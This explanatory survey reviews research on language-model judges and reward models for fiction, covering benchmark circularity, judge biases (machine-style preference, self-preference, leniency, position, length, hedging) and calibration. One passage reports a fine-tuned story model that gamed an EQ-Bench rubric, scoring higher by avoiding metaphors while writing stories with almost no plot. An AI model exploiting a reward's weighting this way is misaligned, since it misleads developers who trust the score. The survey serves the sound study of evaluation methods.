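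Summary quality also seems to matter. When the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries, GPT-4o's overall correlation fell from 0.134 to 0.101 and DeepSeek-v2.5's from 0.144 to 0.108. Yang and Jin don't consider this decline significant, and they recommend using a cheap model to write the summaries and a better one to judge them.

Their own judge, NovelCritique, also works from summaries. They made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on the filtered Goodreads reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. Its correlation with readers' ratings was 0.277, which corresponds to ordering 63.9% of pairs correctly. The standard chat version of the same model reached only 0.124. The summaries therefore contained more information about readers' opinions than the general-purpose judges could use, and training on real reviews helped a small model more than size had helped the large ones.

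NovelCritique, like the other judges, receives each book's genre and premise, so some of this gain may come from learning which kinds of novel get high ratings on Goodreads. That knowledge wouldn't help it choose between eight stories written for the same prompt.

### Choosing the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to that one. Its benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 sets of four stories that share a premise. The stories average 3,011 words. A reward model or LLM judge has to pick the story labelled best in each set, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

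GPT-4o did best among the existing models, with 66.3%, followed by Grok-3 with 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 56.8%. Most purpose-trained reward models did much worse. ArmoRM reached 49.7%, the larger of two Skywork models 32.7%, and QRM only 14.9%, well below chance. Lambert reports the opposite pattern on general benchmarks, where purpose-trained reward models tend to beat prompted judges. Training on ordinary chatbot answers apparently teaches reward models little about stories.

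Xia and colleagues also grouped the sets by the quality that most distinguished the best story from the others. GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of the sets where that quality was fluency, but on only 63.4% where it was coherence. A judge can detect fluent prose in any paragraph, but has to relate different parts of the story to assess coherence.

Finding the best of four stories is harder than choosing between two, so the 66.3% can't be compared directly with the 64% that the best judge managed on WritingPreferenceBench. If the three losing stories are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed, a judge that finds the best of four 66.3% of the time would choose correctly between two about 83% of the time, which is far better than 64%. One possible reason for the difference is the way the stories in StoryRMB got their labels.

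### When a language model supplies the labels

If a language model decides which text in a benchmark is better, the benchmark measures agreement with that model, and agreement with readers only indirectly. Suppose the labelling model agrees with readers on 70% of pairs. A judge that reproduces its every choice scores 100% on the benchmark but still agrees with readers only 70% of the time. Now take a better judge that agrees with readers on 85% of pairs and makes its mistakes independently. It matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

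0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64

The better judge scores 64% and the worse one 100%. A developer who relied on this benchmark would choose the wrong judge.

StoryRMB is only partly open to this objection, because Xia and colleagues involved people in every label. In 624 of the sets, language models wrote all four stories and four other models scored them. In 394 of these sets, the scores produced similar rankings. Annotators then checked the combined ranking, which was kept if they couldn't decide. In the other 230 sets, the models disagreed strongly, and people ranked the stories themselves.

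The remaining 509 sets each contain one human story from an online writing forum and three by language models. The researchers presumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it. They started with 600 such sets and dropped the 91 that the annotators were unsure about. By these numbers, the annotators never judged a machine-written story better than the human one, which suggests that the presumption strongly influenced the result.

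Xia and colleagues tested a widely used method of scoring stories with a language model on both parts of the benchmark. It picked the labelled story in 94% of the sets written entirely by machines, but in only 54% of those with a human story. Circularity probably explains part of the 94%, but not all of it. To reach 94% overall, the method must have been right on at least 84% of the 230 sets that people ranked from scratch, even if it was right on all 394 that models had ranked. The 54% could mean that LLM judges undervalue human writing, or that the human story wasn't always the best of the four. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

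The same uncertainty affects StoryReward, a reward model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% on the StoryRMB benchmark, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B itself. About 30,000 of the training pairs set a human story as the winner over a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite. The human story is also the correct answer in 45% of the benchmark's sets, so part of the gain may come from recognising human prose.

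A second experiment is more convincing because it involved no human-written stories. Llama 3.1-70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and annotators ranked all 16. Several reward models then each selected the best story for each premise. Against each other model, StoryReward selected the lower-ranked story in fewer than 30% of cases. It can evidently tell better machine-written stories from worse ones, which a reward model needs to do in training.

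*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests more than 20 reward models on long answers and concludes that the models still cannot judge such answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the benchmark's texts average about 3,000 tokens, and an LLM judge produced most of its labels. This makes circularity a more serious concern, since the low scores may partly reflect the reward models' disagreement with that one judge.

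The benchmark also tests how well reward models detect an error in a long answer, which depends less on taste. Performance varied with the position of the error and the length of the answer, and the pattern differed between reward models that output only a score and generative ones. A developer therefore can't assume that an error in the middle of a long text will lower the reward as much as the same error elsewhere.

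Researchers can avoid circular labels by collecting preferences that readers have already expressed. LitBench, which Fein and colleagues published in 2025, contains 43,827 human-labeled pairs of creative texts from Reddit, according to Xia and colleagues. Xia and colleagues took about 6,000 of StoryReward's training pairs from the Chinese site Douban and treated the more widely read story as the better one. No language model chooses the winner in these pairs, but a story's popularity also depends on its title, the author's following and when it appeared.

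### Why training papers report higher agreement

Researchers who use LLM judges in training often report higher agreement with people. Before training with Qwen-Plus, Lei and colleagues checked several models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people on 82% of the 300 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 76%, Qwen-Plus on 75% and GPT-4o on 70%. Guessing would get only about 33%, because ties were allowed. These results are compatible with the 51% to 64% on WritingPreferenceBench, because the two tests asked people to judge different things.

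One difference is that Lei and colleagues used the majority verdict of five annotators. Suppose every pair has a more popular text, which each reader picks 75% of the time. A judge that always picks that text will agree with a single reader on 75% of pairs, but with the majority of five on 90%. Majority labels can therefore raise measured agreement considerably even when the judge is the same. But they probably explain little of the gap here, because WritingPreferenceBench also combined several evaluators' opinions and left out the closest pairs.

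The choice of pairs probably matters more. An ordinary sample of answers includes some that ignore an instruction, invent a fact or stop too early, which both people and language models can spot. WritingPreferenceBench removed such texts before anyone compared the rest. The subject matter also differs. Only about a third of the requests in Lei and colleagues' training data were literary or creative, and most of the others were academic, business, legal or instructional. If the 300 test pairs had a similar mix, most of them involved texts with clearer standards than stories have.

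Lei and colleagues' guidelines also stressed correct content and the proper use of sources, which a judge can often check against the request. The evaluators for WritingPreferenceBench instead scored creativity, style and emotional resonance. Qwen-Plus's 75% agreement on Lei and colleagues' task is good evidence that it can tell a sound business report from a faulty one, but much weaker evidence that it can choose between two competent ghost stories.

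## Which biases distort a judge's verdict on creative writing?

A judge is biased if it consistently errs in the same direction, for example by overrating long texts. Averaging its repeated scores doesn't remove this error. The ideal test changes one feature of a text, such as its length, and keeps the quality the same. This is easier with a factual answer than with a story, so much of the evidence on fiction is indirect. Some judges clearly give nearly every competent story top marks, and some choose between two stories based on the order in which they appear. It is less certain whether judges in general prefer machine writing.

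### A preference for machine writing

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and an LLM judge rated the same 200 short stories. Half were human stories chosen at random from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts and stories from Reddit. The other half came from five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3), which each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words for other prompts from the same collection. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 115 human raters included professors, students and people outside universities, and each story received 2.2 ratings on average. Neither the raters nor the judge knew where a story came from.

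Both scored 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The judge scored each quality in a separate request so that, for example, fluent prose would not raise the originality score. In the table of average scores, "usefulness" means how well the story fits the request.

| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
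| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

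Readers gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on ten of the 11 qualities, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 and gave them a perfect average on six. Across all 11 qualities, the AI stories led by an average of 0.14 points with readers and 0.40 with the judge.

This judge's preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two sets of stories were written for different prompts and translation may have hidden some differences from the readers. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, which may have made them read more like machine-written ones.

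The judge also ranked the human stories differently than readers did. Its scores for elaboration had a Kendall correlation of 0.31 with theirs, the highest of the 11, compared with 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Some of the shortfall comes from noise in the readers' scores, since each story had only two ratings. If the readers agreed with each other about as well as the two annotators whom Rajendhran and colleagues hired, and scores are normally distributed, even a perfect judge would reach only about 0.54. The correlation for surprise is still far below that, so the judge's scores for surprise were almost unrelated to the readers'.

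Tutone and colleagues also computed each story's perplexity under the judge model, which is higher when the wording is less predictable. Perplexity correlated negatively with the scores for all 11 qualities, weakly for surprise and creativity and moderately for originality and novelty. The judge therefore tended to rate stories with more predictable wording as more surprising and original, though one might expect the opposite.

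Perplexity is a crude measure of surprise, since a spelling mistake raises it and a plot twist in plain words may not. Readers' ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose. Among the AI stories alone, perplexity had a very weak positive relation to the judge's scores, so the judge's preference for the AI stories probably explains part of the overall result.

### Evidence from other judges

Purpose-trained reward models may also show this preference. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did significantly worse on the StoryRMB sets of four stories that include one written by a human, although the human's story may not always have been the best of the four.

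Other judges have favoured human writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score 300 plots from 1 to 5. The 150 human plots averaged 2.69 and the 150 by language models averaged 2.02. People also judged the human plot more creative in 88 of 100 pairs. Two Gemini judges that Rajendhran and colleagues tested on EQ-Bench Longform also gave human stories a higher average than those by any of the nine language models.

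The choice of judge seems to matter a lot. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of story retelling, Gemini 3 Flash's scores for 200 stories had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the median score of three annotators. Two smaller judges reached 0.25 and 0.30. An average annotator's correlation with the median of the other two was 0.40, so Gemini agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because a median of three people is a steadier target than a median of two. The criteria were narrower than creativity and included whether a story was logical and complete.

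*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports similarly high agreement on 100 samples. Annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the judge agreed with their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. For quality, as opposed to diversity, the judge agreed with the annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other.

A judge's preference for machine writing is a bias only if readers don't share it, and sometimes they do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues compared language models with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, using both MFA-trained and general readers as judges. According to the summary in *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool developed with writers, MFA-level judges in blind tests found that models fine-tuned on particular authors succeeded in writing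 short prose in those authors' styles. A benchmark that always treats the human text as better can therefore count a sound verdict as a bias.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes an earlier study by Chakrabarty's group. The group adapted the Torrance tests, a standard measure of creative thinking, to fiction and compared the verdicts of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 with those of experts. The models could not apply the tests as the experts did. All three date from 2023 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current judges.

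### A judge's preference for its own writing

Tutone and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 was biased towards machine style. They call this self-preference, but Llama 3.3 had written none of the stories it judged. Self-preference would favour the judge's own story over another model's, whereas a bias towards machine style would favour almost any language model's story over a person's. A developer can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge unrelated to the policy, but this won't remove the bias towards machine style if judges from different companies share it.

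In a GRPO group, the same policy writes every rollout, so any fixed bonus the judge gives machine-written text cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. The judge's preference for particular stylistic habits still affects how rollouts score relative to each other, because some show more of those habits than others.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own texts may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a trusted "gold" score from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answer 8 and the gold score is 7.5, only the extra 0.5 counts as possible bias. By this measure, larger models tended to show less self-preference than smaller ones. Putting all the answers into one style also reduced self-preference, so judges probably favor their own answers partly because the style is familiar.

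Difficult questions can also give a false impression of self-preference, because a judge makes more mistakes on them no matter who wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore adds a comparison with another model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own inferior answer in 30% of difficult cases, and prefers the other model's inferior answer in 25% of the same cases. Its self-preference is then 5 percentage points, and the other 25 are ordinary error.

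In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool, so the material had no prose style. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they scored their own slightly lower than others'. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A developer can avoid this labelling effect by leaving authorship out of the prompt.

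Rajendhran and colleagues offer some evidence against strong self-preference in fiction. Gemini 3 Flash compared stories in pairs, including its own and those of POLARIS-9B, a much smaller model. Its verdicts gave its own stories lower Elo ratings than POLARIS-9B's on both sets of prompts (1620 against 1661, and 1335 against 1419). However, POLARIS-9B had been trained on Flash's scores, so its stories were unusually well suited to that judge. Flash could also have overrated its own stories and still ranked them below POLARIS-9B's.

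GPT-5.4's scores for its own writing are hard to interpret too. On EQ-Bench Longform, it gave its own stories 70.2 and human ones 68.3, while both Gemini judges put the human stories first. But on an earlier version of the POLARIS rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored GPT-5.4's stories 10.1 points above human ones, while GPT-5.4 scored them 5.5 points above.

### When nearly everything scores 5

Leniency does little harm to GRPO as long as the judge inflates every text's score equally. It becomes a serious problem at the top of the scale, where a good story and an excellent one both get 5. In the Bologna experiment by Tutone and colleagues, every AI story got 5 for creativity, although five different models had written them. Identical scores can't rank the stories, and their rank correlation with readers' scores can't be computed because the formula would divide by zero.

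A policy learns nothing from eight rollouts that all score 5, but nearly uniform scores can be more harmful. If seven stories score 5 and one scores 4, GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of 0.38 and gives the eighth −2.65. The policy then moves strongly away from the eighth story because of a one-point deduction that may have been a mistake.

A judge may not use all of a numbered scale. When Lu and colleagues gave judges scoring criteria for novelty, the scores bunched in the middle and upper part of the scale, and 1 and 2 were rare. In some cases nearly every text got the same score. A judge may also score a text highly despite faults that people notice. Rajendhran and colleagues showed their annotators a POLARIS-9B ghost story. The judge gave it 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the annotators gave it 3 and 2.

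### Originality

A judge can also be too strict. Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 150 human plots and none of the 150 machine plots passed. If all the human plots count as creative and all the machine plots as uncreative, the judge was right about 153 of 300, or 51%, which Lu and colleagues call close to random guessing.

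The judge was probably better at ranking than that figure suggests. Its scores averaged 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for machine plots, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen machine plot about 76% of the time. GRPO needs a correct order, not a pass mark. Still, telling human plots from machine plots is easier than finding the most original of eight plots by the same model.

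Rewording a plot didn't change the scores much. Lu and colleagues collected three versions of the same film plots from different websites, and the judge's average scores were 2.85, 2.85 and 2.65. This is modest evidence that the scores depended on the events and not only on the prose.

They also compared human and LLM scores directly, but for scientific papers. The LLM judges read the introductions of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and scored each paper's contribution to the field. The Pearson correlation with the reviewers' scores was 0.159, and the highest for any judge was 0.234. The reviewers assessed whole papers, so part of the disagreement may come from what the judges hadn't read. These correlations don't show how well a judge recognises an original story.

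### Order and repetition

A judge has a position bias if it favours a text because of where the text appears in the prompt. Rajendhran and colleagues tested for this by showing judges each pair of stories in both orders. They grouped the pairs by the gap between the judge's own rubric scores for the two stories. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the order changed.

| Difference in rubric score | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
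|---|---|---|
| 0–5 points | 31% | 58% |
| 5–15 | 31% | 52% |
| 15–30 | 31% | 64% |
| 30–60 | 50% | 85% |
| Over 60 | 87% | 99% |

A judge that chose at random would keep its verdict for half of the pairs when the order was swapped, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 31%. This suggests that position often decided the outcome, even when Gemini's own scores for the two stories differed by 30 points. Gemini's scores also contradicted its direct comparisons. It scored Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.4-mini, 83.0 to 74.9, but preferred Opus in only 9% of comparisons between them. Judging each pair in both orders keeps position from favouring one story, but a verdict that reverses still doesn't show which story is better.

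In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how consistently two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks when they repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 86% of a judge's verdicts on a task matched its most common verdict for that task. By these figures, two single runs would agree roughly 80% of the time. The instability was concentrated in about half of the tasks, especially in coding, writing and reasoning.

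The two judges' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, Cohen's kappa 0.51) but differed on two of the three writing tasks. With so few tasks, the 76% could be off by about 16 percentage points, and the study can't give a separate estimate for fiction.

GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 tasks (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first position. The evidence is ambiguous because Yagubyan describes the order as randomised but also treats answer A as the one presented first. GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so a preference for its own writing could explain part of the result, as Yagubyan acknowledges. GPT-4.1-mini chose answer A on 59% of tasks, which is compatible with chance.

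Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict about 95% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a single run. But rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so even a stable verdict can depend on the wording.

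When the same judges scored the answers one at a time, the average scores for the two answers to a task usually differed by less than half a point out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose exaggerates small differences. But real differences might not have shown up in the scores, because both sets of answers averaged more than 9, which left little room for higher scores.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

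Repeating a comparison measures a judge's reliability (how far it agrees with itself), but not its validity (whether its verdicts reflect the quality it is supposed to measure). For example, a judge that always chooses the more ornate story is perfectly reliable. If readers prefer that story in half of the pairs, the judge agrees with them 50% of the time, and repeating each comparison 11 times would not raise that figure.

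Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 20 solutions to practical problems three times each. Its verdict stayed the same for 8 of them, but was right for only about 3 of those 8. Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, since two judges can share a taste that readers don't have.

### Length and ornament

A judge has a length bias, also called verbosity bias, if it prefers the longer of two equally good texts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by testing both padded answers and answers that are longer because they are more complete. Three of the four judges favoured the padding, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly penalised it, scoring −0.12. All four chose the complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they were not simply rewarding length.

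The effect of padding on a judge's score seems to depend on the kind of padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used factual answers built from a fixed number of true and false statements to control their quality. Several judges, including GPT-4o-mini and models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families, tended to reward answers lengthened with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Obvious filler lowered the scores. Judges with this bias apparently respond to the appearance of substance rather than to word count.

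*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much smaller effects. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the largest length bias among 21 judges was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that newer models have largely overcome the problem, but they warn against generalising from one rubric and one way of measuring length. GPT-4o-mini's different result on the factual answers supports that warning.

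None of these three tests used fiction. A researcher can add an empty clause to a factual answer without changing its accuracy, but an extra paragraph of description changes a story's pace and atmosphere. Some readers will think the added paragraph has improved the story.

The POLARIS results offer indirect evidence about how a judge treats ornate prose. GPT-5.4 scored POLARIS-9B's stories 14.5 out of 20 for "purple prose" and 16.3 for forced poetry and metaphor, where higher is worse. Human annotators also found some of POLARIS-9B's prose heavy, so GPT-5.4 could recognise ornate writing. Its effect on the total score depended on how the rubric weighted it.

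A rubric can penalize ornate writing too heavily. The standard formula for EQ-Bench Longform gives forced poetry and metaphor five times the weight of any other quality. Rajendhran and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model scored 41.9 by this formula, above its starting model's 32.2, although its stories had almost no plot or character. It earned most of its points by avoiding metaphors. When all the qualities had equal weight, it scored 26.0 and the starting model scored 42.6.

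In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), GPT-4o wrote stories from the premises of ten winning entries in flash-fiction competitions, each about 500 words long. Readers who didn't know who had written each story recognised GPT-4o's as kitschy, even when they liked them better than the human ones. A judge that rewards kitsch may therefore favour stories that some readers enjoy but others consider poor.

### From short stories to longer ones

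Most of these findings come from texts far shorter than a book. The AI stories in the Bologna experiment and all the stories in the kitsch experiment were about 500 words or shorter, and Lu and colleagues used plot summaries. Only three of Yagubyan's 29 tasks were writing tasks. A 300-word story has little structure, so style probably affects its score more than it should affect a novel's. But a judge that can't follow a novel's plot might rely on style even more.

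GPT-5.4's scores in the POLARIS test show that a result for short stories can reverse at greater length. It gave its own stories 76.9 and human ones 68.1 for requests of up to 4,000 words, 72.1 and 68.2 for 4,000 to 8,000 words, and 59.5 and 71.4 for 8,000 to 12,000 words. If GPT-5.4 does favour its own style, that preference was too weak to outweigh the faults it found in its longest stories. The longest group had only 30 prompts, and even 12,000 words is a small fraction of a typical novel.

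## Can a judge handle uncertainty?

Evaluating a text can involve several kinds of uncertainty. A report may describe a cause as only probable. Two readers may rate a story differently, both for good reasons. The judge may be wrong, and its stated confidence may or may not reflect this. A thriller is meant to keep its readers in doubt. Researchers have mostly tested judges on one kind of uncertainty at a time, using short texts.

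### Judges that penalise doubt

Careful writers of research reports state how sure they are of each finding. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used a benchmark called EMBER to test whether judges mark answers down for such statements. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions that people had already marked as right or wrong. They made two extra versions of each answer, one with a confident phrase such as "very confidently" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and had to say whether that version was correct.

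The table shows how often each judge accepted 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written.

| Judge | Unchanged | With a confident phrase | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging made GPT-4o reject almost one in five correct answers that it would otherwise have accepted. It also made GPT-4o reject more of the wrong answers (88.6% instead of 82.1%). The researchers conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to hedging phrases, but GPT-4o was much more sensitive here than Llama-3-70B.

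The researchers also gave the judges 823 pairs of answers in which only one was correct. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-70B's from 88.5% to 72.0%. Hedging also changed which model looked better. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% when GPT-4o's answers were hedged.

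The hedges barely affected human judges. Three annotators judged 100 unchanged answers with 87.3% accuracy, three others judged the confident versions with 87.3% accuracy, and another three judged the hedged versions with 87.0% accuracy. However, they only had to check correctness. If the task is to rate helpfulness, a lower score for needless doubt about a simple fact may be fair.

All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of current models. EMBER also contains no fiction, where the doubt is usually a narrator's or a character's. A writer may include "I think it was a Tuesday" to show that the narrator's memory is failing, and a judge that marks it down would be penalising characterisation.

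### When one label isn't enough

Suppose a story ends with a woman travelling for two days to see her estranged father and turning back at his gate. When 100 readers have to call the ending either moving or evasive, 49 choose moving and 51 choose evasive. A benchmark that keeps only the majority vote labels the ending evasive, although two changed votes would have reversed the label.

The readers might answer differently if they could tick every description they found reasonable. Suppose 41 of the 51 who chose "evasive" would also accept "moving", but only 9 of the 49 who chose "moving" would also accept "evasive". Then 90 readers would accept "moving" and 60 would accept "evasive". Three judges that rate this ending repeatedly would compare as follows.

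| Judge's answers | Match with the majority label | Distance from the readers' split | Readers who accept the answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "evasive" | 100% | 49 points | 60% |
| Each answer half the time | 50% | 1 point | 75% |
| Always "moving" | 0% | 51 points | 90% |

Both labels are defensible, and each measure favours a different judge. This is the practical problem with rating indeterminacy.

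Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, developed a framework for this problem (the paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*). They separate three reasons why people's recorded ratings differ: raters interpret the text differently, they make careless errors, and they have to pick one answer even when several seem reasonable. In symbols,

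recorded choices = F × (E × θ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who hold each set of reasonable answers, E describes how errors change those sets, and F describes how raters pick one answer from a set.

In the example, 40 of 100 readers accept only "moving", 10 accept only "evasive", and 50 accept both. When forced to choose, 41 of the 50 who accept both pick "evasive", which brings its total to 51. But a group in which 49 readers accept only "moving" and 51 accept only "evasive" would produce the same votes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, forced choices can't reveal the sets of answers readers accept unless the form has an option for every possible set. Here, adding a "both" option would be enough.

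In the simulations, a single rater's answer led to a different decision from that of the whole population on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. A form with complete options did as well with one rating per item as an incomplete form did with three. Agreement with a single label became unreliable when people and judges tended to resolve ambiguous cases in opposite directions.

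The researchers then compared five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so the researchers had to assume how many raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic". They measured how often each judge's decision to allow or block a comment matched the decision implied by the human ratings.

If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, with 61% of decisions matching. If 30% would have accepted it, Mistral Small was best with 84%, and Claude matched 55%. But Claude ranked first in both cases on the usual measure, agreement with the majority label.

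Using sets of acceptable answers was not always better. At 30%, one such measure selected a judge that matched 79% of decisions, close to the best. At zero, it selected Mistral Small, which matched only 6%. The best judge therefore depended on an assumption that no one could settle from the recorded labels. Toxic comments are also very different from stories, although forced choices are a problem for both.

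A judge could predict how readers will divide between labels instead of choosing one. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted the share of people who chose each answer.

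Lail measured the error by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares, which gives 0 for a perfect prediction and at most 2. Two random halves of the 100 people differed by 0.158. The judge's error was about three times as large, equivalent to putting roughly a quarter of the people in the wrong category. Its average confidence in these predictions was above 90 out of 100.

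### Confidence without accuracy

Other judges are overconfident too. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong. The study measured confidence in three ways: the confidence the judge stated, how often its most common verdict came up when each comparison was repeated ten times, and the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

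They compared confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error. This measure groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a judge reports 90% confidence for 100 verdicts and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, no better than guessing. Its calibration error was 39 points for stated confidence, 47 for repeated verdicts and 45 for its own probabilities. Qwen3-235B did much better, with 77.4% of verdicts right and a calibration error of 12 points for stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3%, with a calibration error of 18 points.

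A developer could adjust the judge's confidence, for instance by treating a stated 90% as 60%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence did not test whether such an adjustment carries over between tasks, so one that works for mathematics may fail for fiction. JudgeBench can't show how confident a judge should be about a story either, because each of its pairs has a correct answer. If readers split almost evenly over whether an ending is moving, a judge that is 95% sure any given reader will find it moving is far too confident, even if a narrow majority does.

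### Disagreement among readers, or ignorance of it

A judge can be uncertain about a story's ending because readers are divided, or because it lacks the information to predict their reactions. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Asking more readers will show how they are divided but won't make them agree, so a developer with a limited budget for human ratings should spend it where the judge's uncertainty is epistemic.

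Lail separates the two by treating the judge's prediction as a certain number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 90% of readers will find an ending moving and the rest will find it evasive, and its prediction counts as five labels. That gives 4.5 labels for "moving" and 0.5 for "evasive". If one of four real readers says "moving" and three say "evasive", the totals are 5.5 and 3.5, so the new estimate is 61% moving. If 40 readers had split evenly instead, the totals would be 24.5 and 20.5, or 54% moving. The judge's mistake matters less as labels accumulate, but the disagreement among readers remains.

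A regression on the labels already collected estimates how much each prediction is worth. It uses features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its predictions vary between prompts, and how similar the item is to others that already have labels. The uncertainty about the next label then divides into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among readers + ignorance of how they divide

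Two endings can have the same estimate, 50% moving and 50% evasive, but different amounts of evidence behind it. The total uncertainty for each is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If the evidence for the first ending is worth only two labels, one "moving" and one "evasive", ignorance accounts for 0.28 of that bit. If the evidence for the second is worth 200 labels, 100 for each answer, ignorance accounts for less than 0.004. A developer who looks only at the total can't tell the two endings apart, although she would learn much more from new readers about the first.

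Lail tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice whose biases were known. Each roll stands for one reader's rating, and the die's bias stands for how readers' ratings are divided. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls from a description of the die. The descriptions ranged from no information about the bias to strong hints. The method then combined these predictions with up to ten real rolls.

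The method separated disagreement from ignorance, though not perfectly. Its estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true unpredictability of the dice and −0.12 with the error in the combined estimate. Its estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.08 with the unpredictability and 0.66 with the error.

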